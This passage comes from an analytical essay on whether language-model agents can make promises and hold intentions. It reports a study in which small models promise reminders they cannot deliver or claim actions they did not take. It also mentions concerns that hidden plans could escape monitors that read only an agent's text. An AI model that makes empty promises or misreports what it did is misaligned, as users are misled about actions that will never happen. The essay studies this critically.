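Whether an agent can keep a promise depends partly on whether it will be running when the promise is due. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. An agent may have no way to send the email it promises or to contact a colleague it says will call, or it may not run again until the user writes.

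Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, received 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A reply failed if it contained an empty promise or claimed that the agent had done something it hadn't. It also failed if the agent had the right tool but made the promise without using it. The table gives the results when the models hadn't been told whether they would run again.

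| What the agent has | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

With no tools, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies. It usually replied that it couldn't do what the user wanted. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Human annotators disagreed with many of its judgements that the small models had failed. Discounting all of these cases lowers the 45.9 per cent to about 31.5 per cent, which is still far above GPT-6.1 Sol's rate.

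Tang and colleagues treat a promise as a relation between two parties, in which one owes the other an action, whereas an intention is a state of one agent. Either can exist without the other, as when someone makes a promise they don't intend to keep. If a chatbot promises a reminder, the user has reason to expect one, whether or not the model intends to send it.

It is hard to find any intention behind an empty promise of this kind, because nothing remains after the reply that could lead to a reminder. But the promise need not be a lie, since the model may have no information about whether it will run again. When Tang and colleagues added this information to the prompt, failures among the small models with no tools fell from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent. Missing information therefore explains many of the promises, though evidently not all.

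If the agent has a scheduler and uses it, the reminder will arrive. The model may retain nothing about the reminder, just as a person can set an alarm and not think about it until it rings. Any continuing commitment then belongs to the whole system, including the scheduler, and not to the language model alone.

### Does the text control the agent?

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each agent has a file of memories, goals and plans in plain English. The harness feeds important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. This plan guides what the agent does unless events lead to a revision. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do,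 and used their answers in its preparations.

On one common philosophical view, wanting a party is being disposed to act in ways that would bring about a party if one's beliefs were true. The agent seems to meet this condition. Dennett's intentional stance also supports attributing this desire to the agent, because it would be hard to explain what all those conversations had in common without referring to the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some theories also require conscious experience, which would exclude the agent if it has none.

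Their argument is about belief and desire, but it extends to intention. The harness uses the chosen plan in determining what the agent does, so the agent's sentences about the party are more than recipes. They have this role in the system whatever we think of the language model by itself.

A critic can reply that the harness only adds the sentence to the model's input, and the model may ignore it. The coding agents dropped steps they had written down, and the agents in the simulated week often failed to act on their to-do lists. Even when an agent's actions match its plan, the plan may not have caused them. The same model wrote the plan and chose the actions, so it might have acted the same way without writing anything.

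We could test whether a robot's written decision controls what it does by editing that decision. We could give two copies of the parcel robot the same memories except for a single line, which says that one has decided on the lift and the other on the ramp. If each follows its own line, the line controls the choice, whereas if both take the lift, it doesn't. A second pair, whose notes differ only in wording, would show whether the robots respond to what the notes mean. Ma and Rui carried out the same kind of test on internal states.

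If the robots ignore the edited line, they might still have intentions, because the plan could be in their internal states. Hanna and Ameisen think hidden plans could be a safety risk, since people who monitor a system by reading its text would miss them. But the tests on verse and short sentences cover only a few words of output, so they give little reason to think a model keeps a hidden plan for a whole delivery.

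If the robots do follow the edited line, they might merely be obeying a note. To test whether the note works as a commitment, we would also have to change the circumstances. A robot that has decided to be in Room 12 at noon should turn down another job at the dock at noon. It should look for the ramp if the lift breaks, and stop if a colleague has already delivered the parcel. It should also notice when a plan doesn't fit its goals. If somebody added a line telling it to throw the parcel away, a robot that treated the plan as a way of getting the parcel delivered would ask why the line was there instead of obeying it.
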